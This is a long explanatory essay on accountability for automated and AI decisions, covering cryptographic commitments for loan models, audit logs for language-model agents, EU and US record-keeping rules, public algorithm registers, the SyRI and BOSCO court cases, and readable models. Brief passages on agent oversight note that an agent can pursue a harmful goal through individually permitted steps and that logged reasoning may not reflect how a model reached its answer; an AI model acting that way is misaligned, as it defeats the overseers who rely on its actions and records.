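An auditor can check that the bank applied its committed model by re-running the case from the file. The bank won't show the applicant the model, so she can't do the same. A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank convince her that the committed model produced her result while revealing nothing else about the model.

The invented loan model is simple enough to show most of the mechanism, which uses a kind of commitment that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991. Everyone agrees on a large prime number p and two other numbers, g and h. To commit to a weight w, the bank picks a secret random number r and publishes the remainder when gʷhʳ is divided by p. Anyone can combine these commitments without learning the weights. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their weights, and raising one to the power x gives a commitment to x times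 its weight.

1. In January the bank commits to the model's four numbers, multiplied by 100 to avoid fractions: −100 for the constant, 5 for income, −90 for missed payments and 10 for years at an address. Call the commitments C₀, C₁, C₂ and C₃.
2. After the refusal, the applicant's software takes her own data (40, 1 and 2) and calculates C₀ × C₁⁴⁰ × C₂ × C₃². This has to be a commitment to her score, although the software has never seen a weight.
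3. The bank tells her that the score is 30, which stands for a z of 0.3, and gives her R, the same combination of its secret random numbers.
4. Her software checks that g³⁰hᴿ equals the number from step 2. If the bank had used other weights, it would need an R that made the two sides agree anyway, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

This procedure still reveals the score, so four applicants with sufficiently different data could pool their scores and solve for the four weights. A full zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing only that the score fell below the committed threshold. For more complicated models, the bank's software breaks the calculation into simple arithmetic steps and proves that it did them all correctly.

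Kroll proposed combining these tools. *Accountable Algorithms*, Microsoft's abstract of a talk he gave, describes a protocol that produces evidence for later oversight even when some or all of a decision policy remains secret. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, an abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes audit logs whose integrity any member of the public can verify.

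Proofs take little computing for small scoring models but a lot for language models. *zkLLM* (Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, 2024) reports a system that took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The run itself takes about a second. Later systems are faster, but proving a result still takes far more computing than producing it. A bank could do this for a sample of disputed cases, though probably not for every document its software summarises. Another method needs less computing. It uses a special chip that signs a statement that a particular program ran on it, but the reviewer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

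A proof covers only the stated model and inputs. If a credit agency wrongly recorded a missed payment, the bank can still prove that its model processed that record correctly. The proof also doesn't show the applicant why she was refused, so it can support an explanation but can't replace one.

### Why replay fails with language models and agents

A reviewer can enter the applicant's data into version 4.2 of the scoring model and get 0.57 again, but rerunning the language model that summarised her documents usually won't produce the same summary.

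Most institutions rent language models that run on the provider's computers. The provider may have withdrawn the version an institution used, or changed instructions the institution never saw. Language models also choose their words partly at random. Turning the randomness off helps, but the answer can still vary because the computers process several customers' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which the computers add numbers, and therefore how they round the results. An institution that runs a model on its own machines can avoid most of these problems by keeping the model file and fixing the software settings, though this usually makes the model slower.

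Agents are also harder to review because the documents they read may change after the decision. Suppose an agent read the applicant's credit file on 4 March and refused the loan, and the credit agency deleted the disputed payment in April. A reviewer who re-runs the agent in May will see it approve the loan, and might wrongly conclude that the bank's system works well. The record therefore has to contain the text the agent retrieved, because a link would lead to the corrected file. Re-running the agent is still a useful test if the reviewer gives it the stored documents. If it approves the application in 40 of 100 runs, the refusal depended partly on chance, which the reviewer could not have learned from any single log entry.

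Even complete logs can be useless. A bank might keep every prompt, lookup and approval but no longer be able to tell which of them belonged to a given decision. *The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) names this failure after the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records. Many cords survive, but the institutions that knew how to read them don't. Tallam proposes giving each decision its own identifier and recording who requested it, under what authority the system acted, what limits applied, which versions ran and what resulted. The record should also separate the evidence the system used, the evidence it could have used but didn't, and the evidence it had no access to. If the system could have read an applicant's letter but never opened it, the letter belongs in the second group, and an ordinary log of what the software read would omit it.

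### Proposals for agents

Several proposals from 2026 would build the record into the way an agent works, so that nobody has to assemble it afterwards.

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes letting an agent plan freely but taking away its power to carry out high-risk actions, such as prescribing a controlled drug or releasing new software. In a version for the bank, the agent submits a proposed refusal to a separate program, the hub, which issues a random identifier for that one action. The agent then requests statements confirming the facts from the credit agency, the income-checking service and the clerk's system. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time and carries its sender's digital signature, so the agent cannot forge one or reuse one from another case. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, applies a fixed rule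 to the confirmed facts, and either sends the letter or blocks it. It then adds the decision and the signed statements to a hash chain, which an outsider can use to recheck the whole decision.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype and acknowledges the scheme's limits. A signature proves that the credit agency vouched for a missed payment, but the agency may still be wrong. A fact can change between the check and the action. The hub enforces its rule even if the rule is bad, and an agent can pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each permitted. Collecting several signed statements also takes time, so he considers the scheme unsuitable for routine operations.

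The hub blocks an action whenever a statement is missing. That is sensible for prescriptions, where failing to act is usually the safer mistake. It could be harmful in a benefits office, where a missing statement would delay a payment that a family needs. The Dutch parents suffered from this kind of delay. A benefits office that adopted the scheme would have to treat withholding money as the high-risk action and require evidence before doing it.

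*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) divides an AI system's reasoning into nine kinds of step, such as retrieving evidence, checking it against rules and challenging a conclusion. Each step produces output in a fixed format, which the system adds to a hash chain as it works. The system also assigns each case to one of four levels of review, and at the two strictest levels it stops until a person has looked at the case.

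Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against health insurers that had refused to approve a treatment in advance. He reports that it decided 91% of them correctly, compared with 55% and 45% for two standard ways of prompting a language model. With each of the standard methods, five or six errors went through without any warning to a human, while with his system none did. Eleven cases are very few, and Seck designed both the system and the test. His summary also counts ten correct answers but describes two cases that the system got wrong, both of which it had sent to a human. Measuring how reliably a system stops when it should is useful whatever the results. But the recorded steps are still text from a language model. The chain proves that the model wrote them at the time, but not that they describe how it reached its answer, which a later section discusses.

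*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) addresses who is responsible for an agent. It argues that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and that its software had permission to act, but not who answers for it legally or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. It proposes an independent registry that ties every agent to an identified person or company, with software checking each action against the applicable legal terms as it happens. This would matter most when agents from several organisations contribute to one decision, for instance when a bank's agent relies on a credit agency's. It is also the most ambitious of these proposals, since it needs new legislation, and the paper lists practical testing among the open questions. A bank that deploys its own agent can already record most of the same information by filling in the authority field.

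### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires documentation and logs for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, starting in December 2027.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 18 | Provider | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | None in this article |
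| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls | Six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs it controls | Six months |

The technical documentation covers the system's purpose, design, data, testing and human oversight. Only the logs can give a reviewer information about an individual applicant, and the Act is vague about what they must contain. Article 12 requires them to record events that help people spot risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked it. A credit-scoring log could probably satisfy the article without recording what the clerk saw.

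The six-month minimum is also short. A company that kept logs only that long would have deleted CK's records years before the European court ruled on her case. The Act does require the period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that companies should keep credit logs for at least as long as people can sue. Other laws may require a longer period, and financial institutions must keep the logs with the files they already hold under financial services law. But data protection law forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so a cautious compliance department could delete everything after six months.

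### Rules for American banks

American lenders have an older and more concrete duty to keep records. Regulation B, which requires them to give reasons for refusing credit, also requires them to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision. The rule doesn't explicitly mention model versions or thresholds.

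Banks long followed guidance, issued by two federal regulators in 2011, to document their models, have independent staff validate them and review each one at least once a year. The regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still describes documentation and a list of models as good practice, but it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

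Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, notes that the revised guidance drops the annual review and loosens expectations for purchased models. The old guidance told banks to obtain evidence from the vendor about how it had developed the model. The new text acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or method, and recommends that the bank work to understand the model and monitor its results. The definition of a model is also narrower, excluding fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. The bank's scoring model would still count, but its rule against lending to bankrupt applicants probably would not.

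The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents as too new and fast-moving. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told the national banks the office supervises about the change. The OCC also promised a request for information on these technologies and withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

By October, the three main federal banking regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence", a term that includes generative AI and agents (OCC, 2026). The framework covers credit decisions and includes a component on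 documentation and auditability. One consideration is whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. But the framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

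An American bank that uses an agent to decide on loans must therefore keep the application and the reasons for the decision, but is only advised to keep a record of the steps in between. Periodic reviews are a poor substitute for that record. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) argues that validation assumes a model behaves the same way from one review to the next, which is not true of a model that is repeatedly retrained. The paper is about investment firms, but a lender that retrains its model every month has the same problem. Unless each record includes the model's version number, the lender can't tell which version refused which applicant.

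### Cost and privacy

Storing records of a scoring model's decisions costs little. If each record is 50 kilobytes, a million fit into 50 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Agents that read long documents produce much more data, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything can require vast amounts of storage. The larger cost is probably staff time, since someone has to decide what to record, connect systems from different suppliers and answer requests. Institutions can limit this cost by keeping full records only for decisions that seriously affect people.

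Privacy is a more serious objection. A good decision record gathers a person's payslips, debts and disputes in one place, where a thief or a curious employee can find them. Cobbe and colleagues add that police and intelligence agencies may take an interest in these records, and that vulnerable people have the most to lose. They recommend encryption, strict limits on access and a log of everyone who opens a record.

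Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the usual solution is to store the personal data separately and put only its hash in the chain. The bank can then delete the data when the time limit for complaints has passed, without breaking the chain. As with a commitment, each record needs a random number included in the hash, because otherwise anyone could guess a score between 0 and 100 and check whether its hash matches. Deletion after a fixed period is also easier to defend than leaving the choice to employees.

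### Accurate records of unjust rules

A bank could keep flawless records of a lending rule that is unfair to everyone in a poor neighbourhood. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) makes this objection in a reply to Kroll and colleagues. It argues that technical tools can't guarantee that a system won't discriminate, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. If past lenders treated a group badly, its members' payment histories may look worse today, and a bank can still prove that it correctly applied its committed model to each of them.

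Cobbe and colleagues concede that records reveal little about questions of power, such as who benefits when an institution automates its decisions. English administrative law has a similar weakness, since its courts mostly leave the merits of a decision alone. A complete log of the Dutch benefits cases would largely have shown officials following a harsh law.

Kim's objection shows that good records do not make a system fair, but it is not a reason to keep worse ones. The Dutch finance ministry could detect the skew towards low earners because it could still examine the model's highest scores. No family could have discovered the skew from its own file, however complete, because it is visible only across many files.

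## The case for public registers, impact assessments and source code

Advocates of public disclosure worry most about faults like the Dutch skew towards low earners. Suppose a benefits system refuses 10% of applicants in one town and 15% in another, and the extra refusals are all mistakes. Five of every 15 people refused in the second town are entitled to the money, but their letters look the same as those sent to the ten who are not. Some of the five may appeal and win, but the agency will treat each case as an isolated error, and only someone who can compare the two towns will look for a common cause.

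Outsiders can't investigate a system they have never heard of. British peers complained that without a central register it was "virtually impossible" to find out where the justice system used AI, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, has listed more than fifty automated systems in government. Its *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* explains that most known uses came to light through laborious research, including freedom of information requests. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says people are "often not aware" that AI is affecting them.

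A public register lets a journalist or a member of parliament look into a system before it has harmed anyone, whereas a right to reasons helps people only after a decision has gone against them.

The weakness of public registers is that institutions write their own entries. If the Dutch benefits office had been required to list the data its model used, it might have left out nationality, just as it gave the regulator a wrong answer in 2017. But it gave that answer in private, whereas staff who knew better could have contradicted a public entry.

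### The British transparency record

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing a single system. The government published it in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a department to publish a record, from the pilot stage onwards, if a system either significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with the public directly. Sorting or scoring cases for an official counts as influence, so a department can't avoid the duty by having an employee sign the decision.

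Whether a system needs a record depends more on its use than on its technology. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record if an archive uses it, but it probably needs one if a department uses it on application forms, because it may misread some people's handwriting more than others'. Models that forecast overall demand for a service are usually exempt, and so is a civil servant's occasional use of a chatbot to summarise meetings.

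The UK government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), divides each record into two tiers. The first describes the system in a few sentences for the general public. The second, for readers such as journalists and researchers, gives the responsible official's post, the supplier, the alternatives the department considered, how staff use the output, how people can appeal, the type of model, its performance, its data, and the known risks. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

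A department decides what to leave out by imagining that someone has requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. It may withhold whatever it could lawfully refuse to release, for instance because of national security or a supplier's commercial interests. Usually it should make a field vaguer instead of leaving it blank, and withhold the whole record only if it could not confirm that the system exists. Under the policy, departments should avoid using commercial secrecy too freely and should tell suppliers that openness is expected when they invite bids.

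The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) has no statutory backing. Departments seeking approval for some digital projects must explain how they are meeting the standard, but answering that they are not does not lead to automatic rejection (UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025)). The standard does not bind police forces, whose decisions can deprive people of their liberty. In its *Response* to an information request, DSIT, the British science ministry, mentions only two records from police forces. The Public Law Project wants a legally enforceable duty, and wants authorities to link to the register wherever people encounter an algorithmic tool. The register held 59 records in May 2025, according to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). A later section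 examines how complete this and other registers are.

### Four other national schemes

The Dutch, American, Canadian and Australian governments have made different choices about what an entry describes and who has to write it.

| Country | What the public can see | Main gaps by design | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | One record for each system that affects or deals with the public | Information exempt under freedom of information law; police and local government not bound | Government policy |
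| Netherlands | One entry for each algorithm, from public bodies at all levels | Systems whose disclosure would hamper operations | Voluntary, though ministries have promised to take part |
| United States | Each federal agency's yearly list of its AI uses | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, sensitive information | Statute and White House instructions |
| Canada | One list covering many federal institutions | Anything missing from the documents behind it | Government policy |
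| Australia | One statement for each agency | Defence and intelligence agencies | Government policy |

The Dutch register opened in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. Entries describe a system's purpose, legal basis, data, risks and human oversight, and some are quite frank about the risks. For example, the police use a model that scores intercepted messages from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to contain a serious threat. *The Netherlands* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2026) notes that the model's entry includes a warning that it may have blind spots and miss threats.

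In 2022 Congress made the American inventories a legal requirement for five years. Agencies must list internal tools as well as those that affect the public, so important entries are mixed in with systems for sorting email. Agencies therefore mark a use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. They must test these systems, assess their impact, and give people a way to appeal. Since April 2026 they have had to stop using any high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

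Canada published its AI Register in November 2025, listing more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees federal administration, compiled the first version from existing material such as impact assessments, answers to members of parliament and replies to information requests. This was quick because the institutions didn't have to complete a new form, but a system that no one had assessed or asked about could easily be missing.

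Australian agencies have had to publish transparency statements since February 2025. Each agency must explain why and in which broad areas it uses AI, how it monitors the results, and whether AI can significantly affect the public without human intervention. It does not have to name individual systems. A woman who lost a payment could learn from the statement that the agency uses AI to deliver services, but not whether a particular model had flagged her. A revised policy, in force since December 2025, requires agencies to register individual uses, but only internally.

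What an entry describes probably matters more for finding faults than how many fields it has. A journalist who hears the same complaint from ten people needs the names of the system and its supplier to request documents. The British and Dutch formats are designed to provide those names, but an Australian statement can be complete without giving the journalist anything specific to request.

### Canada's impact assessment

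Most register entries describe a system that an institution has already decided to use, whereas an impact assessment is meant to influence that decision. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an assessment before they start using software to make or support administrative decisions, and to publish the results.

The assessment has about a hundred questions. Some cover risk factors, such as whether the applicants are vulnerable, how long the effects of a decision last, and whether the system uses personal data. Points for these answers add up to the raw impact score. Other questions cover what the department has done to reduce the risk, such as consulting experts or testing the data for bias, and these answers produce a mitigation score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the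 government deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% is level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effects | Slight and brief | Moderate, short-term | Serious, hard to reverse | Very serious, irreversible |
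| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Explanation | General account of common results | Reasons for a refusal | Reasons for a refusal | Reasons for a refusal |
| Who may decide | The system | The system | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
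| Approval | No special approval | No special approval | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a department wants to automate decisions about a disability benefit, and the system's raw impact score is 55% of the maximum, which is level III. If its mitigation score reaches 80%, a 15% deduction lowers the impact score to 46.75%, which is level II. At 79% there is no deduction. One more answer about mitigation can therefore remove the requirement that a human make the final decision, although a wrongful refusal has the same consequences for a disabled person.

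The department also scores its own system, so it has a reason to understate the risks. Publication is the main check on this. A disability charity that reads the answers can object that a lost benefit is not a short-term effect, or ask for the bias test the department claims to have run. A questionnaire with fixed scores is easier to challenge than an essay on the system's risks, because the charity can calculate which level the system would have reached with a more honest answer.

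### Impact assessments and registration in the EU

The AI Act requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The assessment has no scores or levels. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that score borrowers, and insurers that price life or health policies. The bank in the earlier examples would therefore have to complete an assessment.

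The deployer sends the results of its impact assessment to the regulator. This duty starts in December 2027, but the Dutch data protection authority has urged organisations to practise now and invited them to try the European template and get feedback (Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*). The public gets much less information. Providers must enter high-risk systems in an EU database, with a short description of each system's purpose, data and logic. Public authorities must add their own use of a system and a summary of their impact assessment. Private deployers have no such duty, so someone refused a loan could look up the scoring model but not the bank's assessment of it. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a part of the database that only authorities can open.

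A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk after all, for example because it only does preparatory work, must still register it. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to abolish this requirement as a needless burden, but the amending law of June 2026 kept it. These entries are arguably among the most useful in the database. A provider that wrongly exempts itself avoids the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, and without the entry outsiders might never learn that it had made that judgement.

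### SyRI: a secret model in court

Two European courts have ruled on how much a government may keep secret about such a system. The first case concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. The law allowed the government to combine records on work, taxes, debts, benefits, housing, education and more, and to run them through a risk model that flagged people for investigation. Authorities used SyRI in selected, mostly poor neighbourhoods and did not automatically tell people that it had flagged them.

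Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the Dutch government over SyRI, its system for flagging possible fraud. The government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But neither they nor the people SyRI had flagged could verify the state's account of the system, including how complex the model was. The judges also saw a risk that the system would unintentionally discriminate against people on low incomes or with a migration background, and could not establish whether the government had dealt with that risk.

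The court decided that a law permitting so much intrusion needed more safeguards and openness than this one offered, but it did not order the government to publish the model. The government could have responded with independent inspection, for example, instead of full publication. It still lost the case because of its secrecy, as it could not show that the system was fair without revealing how it worked.

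### BOSCO: a demand for the code itself

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, had heard from people BOSCO had wrongly turned down. FSFE (2026), a European association that campaigns for free software, describes one woman whose application BOSCO discarded automatically. In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the technical specification, the test results and the source code, which is the text of the program as its programmers wrote it. Spain's transparency council granted the first two requests but refused the one for the source code.

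The documents were already useful. Civio found errors in them and reported these to the government, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024). It said, for example, that the program refused widows who qualified. Civio went to court for the code so that it could check the rest of the program, but lost in 2021 and again on appeal in April 2024.

Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the case, sets out the appeal court's reasons. The appeal judges held that copyright protects computer programs and that a public body can own that copyright. They also accepted a government expert's warning about "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers have not yet discovered or fixed. An attacker who studied the code might find one and reach connected databases with records on people's income, disabilities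 and experience of domestic violence. Finally, they regarded BOSCO as a mere tool. Anyone it turned down could still challenge the decision in court, where a judge would apply the law and not the program.

Under the last argument, the individual's right to appeal would replace public scrutiny. A widow who wins her appeal gets her discount, but the program keeps refusing other widows, many of whom won't appeal over an electricity bill.

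On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. According to FSFE, the judges held that people may need source code to verify automated government decisions, that copyright does not automatically prevent access to it, and that security must be weighed against democratic accountability. They considered openness especially important in systems that affect social rights.

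The security argument was the stronger of the two, but the government overstated it. Disclosure can help an attacker, and the people whose records are at risk gain little from reading code. But many secure programs have public code, and outsiders who read it can report flaws as well as exploit them. The British guidance on transparency records calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and says that if publishing a record would endanger a system, the system probably has flaws that need fixing anyway. A transparency record contains far less than source code, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a government that relies on secrecy to protect sensitive databases has a security problem even if it wins in court.

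Copyright was a weak objection here partly because the ministry owned BOSCO, so no supplier stood to lose business. A court weighing the same interests might protect a program that a company sells to several governments. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) interprets the judgment as requiring transparency from any public algorithm that affects people's rights. That may be optimistic, since the judges were balancing the interests in one particular case. Civio's next requests will test how far the ruling extends. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), it is preparing requests for other systems, including algorithms in social security and public employment services.

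### What source code reveals

An invented example shows what code can add to design documents. Suppose the law grants a discount to households with an income of no more than 12,000, and the design document says the same. The programmer writes:

`if income < 12000: grant_discount()`

The program refuses a household that earns exactly the limit of 12,000, because the programmer typed "<" (less than) where the law requires "<=" (less than or equal to). The design document is correct, and test cases with incomes of 11,000 and 13,000 would give the right results. Anyone who compares the code with the statute can see the mistake and that it affects every household at the limit.

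For a program with fixed rules, the code is effectively the version of the law that the agency applies. It also shows what happens in cases the statute never mentions. If a tax record is missing, for example, one program might ask the applicant for documents and another might refuse her. Readers still need to know that the agency runs the version it disclosed, and the cryptographic commitments described in the previous section could help establish this. They also can't tell from the code whether the databases it consults contain errors.

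Before the Supreme Court, Civio offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision. That part would have been enough to find the mistake in the example, and would have revealed less to an attacker than the full code. It might not have included a mistake in how the program reads a tax record, since that could be elsewhere in the code.

Readers learn much less from the code of a trained model. Its weights, such as the −0.9 for a missed payment in the invented loan model, are usually in a separate file. A reader who had only the program could not tell how much a missed payment matters. The file would let her work out the whole loan model, because it has just four numbers. A large neural network may have billions, and publishing them all would not let anyone read off the reasons for a refusal.

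Many systems combine both kinds of software. The British guidance includes a fictional council that allocates school places with a rule-based program. A supplier's neural network estimates the travel time to school, which is one of the program's inputs. A parent who read the rules could confirm that the council gives priority to shorter journeys, but could not find out why the network estimated her daughter's journey at 40 minutes and the neighbour's at 25.

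Some code for trained models is still worth reading. The training code for a fraud model shows which data the developers used and what they trained the model to predict. A model trained on proven fraud is very different from one trained on cases that staff merely found suspicious, even if the institution calls both fraud detection. With a language model, the most informative text is often the institution's instructions to the model, which might include treating gaps in employment as a warning sign. These are usually in ordinary language, so a journalist could read them without a programmer's help, but the model may not always follow them.

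Outsiders can learn more by running a trained model than by reading it. If an institution releases the model's parameters or lets researchers submit invented applicants, researchers can change one fact at a time and compare the results across thousands of cases. Releasing the parameters can help people game the system, and it can expose personal data because some models retain traces of the data they were trained on. Supervised access avoids most of these risks, but the public then has to rely on whoever gets access.

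## The case for models that people can read, and whether other models' explanations are true

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that institutions should not make serious decisions with models that nobody can read, such as most large neural networks. She wants them to use models simple enough for people to follow, so that the model's workings are the explanation.

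### Why an explanation can be wrong

Many explanations of a complex model come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin points out that the imitation can't be perfect, because an institution with a perfect imitation could use it instead of the original. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

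An imitation can also make the right predictions for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using only age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in American data, so an imitation that used race could make nearly the same predictions. Anyone using the imitation to explain the model could then conclude that it predicted an arrest because the prisoner is black, which would be false. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted its own model, which included race, to COMPAS's scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin's criticism concerns only whether COMPAS uses race as an input, and a system that ignores race can still make more mistakes about black defendants.

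Complexity causes practical errors too. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error on their form (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS omits it.

### Models short enough to read

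Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules and a default, which an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
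4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can prove that most of them can't be the best without trying them, and it found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

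A readable model can still be unfair. The first rule classifies a 19-year-old man with no record as a likely offender, but not a woman of the same age who also has no record. His lawyer can at least see this and object to it.

Other readable models add up points. One that Rudin describes gives a released prisoner a point for each of four facts about age and past arrests, and deducts a point for being 40 or older. A total of −1 corresponds to an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years, a total of 1 to 50%, and a total of 4 to 95.3%. An algorithm chose these points from data, whereas doctors, who have used such scores for decades, usually choose the points by hand.

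Additive models allow more detail. A bank could score applicants with

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years at address)

Each f is a curve the bank can print on a page. The invented loan model is the simplest version, since all its curves are straight lines. If the income curve bends, an extra 10,000 could matter a lot for someone who earns 20,000 and hardly at all for someone who earns 150,000.

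In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models predicted defaults in FICO's data as well as black boxes did, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

Some additive models can't be read in practice. To gain accuracy, developers often add terms for pairs of inputs, such as income and age, and a bank can draw each of these terms as a contour map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular methods produce maps so jagged that nobody can interpret them or check them against what lenders know. Koike restricts each map to a single smooth hill and reports accuracy comparable to standard additive models on six datasets. A regulator that approved all additive models would therefore approve some that no loan officer could follow.

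### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. Her theoretical argument is that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and if this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. The later survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also maintains that simple and accurate models exist for many real datasets.

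This argument implies that a bank could have chosen an equally accurate model that would have approved the woman it refused, since such models may still disagree about individual applicants. A readable model can show her why she was refused, but not why the bank chose that model over the others.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model instead of a black box varies widely. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression, the standard simple model, scored 0.701 and the best black box 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.358 against 0.974 for the best black box, but a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932. An analyst who picked the better of these two simple models for each dataset would have lost between 0.015 and 0.19. The paper's own model, a neural network that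 its developers consider fully interpretable, came within 0.02 of the best black box on six of the seven datasets.

Other comparisons also find modest losses. The 2025 review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a limited penalty across 16 pharmaceutical tasks and no direct trade-off in a study of public policy problems. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. For a lender, these scores would mean that, given a random pair of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, the black box would rank them correctly 91.7% of the time and the additive model 90%. Systematic evidence is still limited. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) tested 16 readable models on a large public collection of datasets because there was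 so little guidance on how such models compare.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter to applicants. If a bank's accuracy falls by one percentage point across 100,000 applications, it makes 1,000 more mistakes, including refusing some people who would have repaid. But a bank that can read its model may find errors in its data and end up with a more accurate model. Rudin saw this happen in a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but correcting the data after interpreting the results improved performance significantly.

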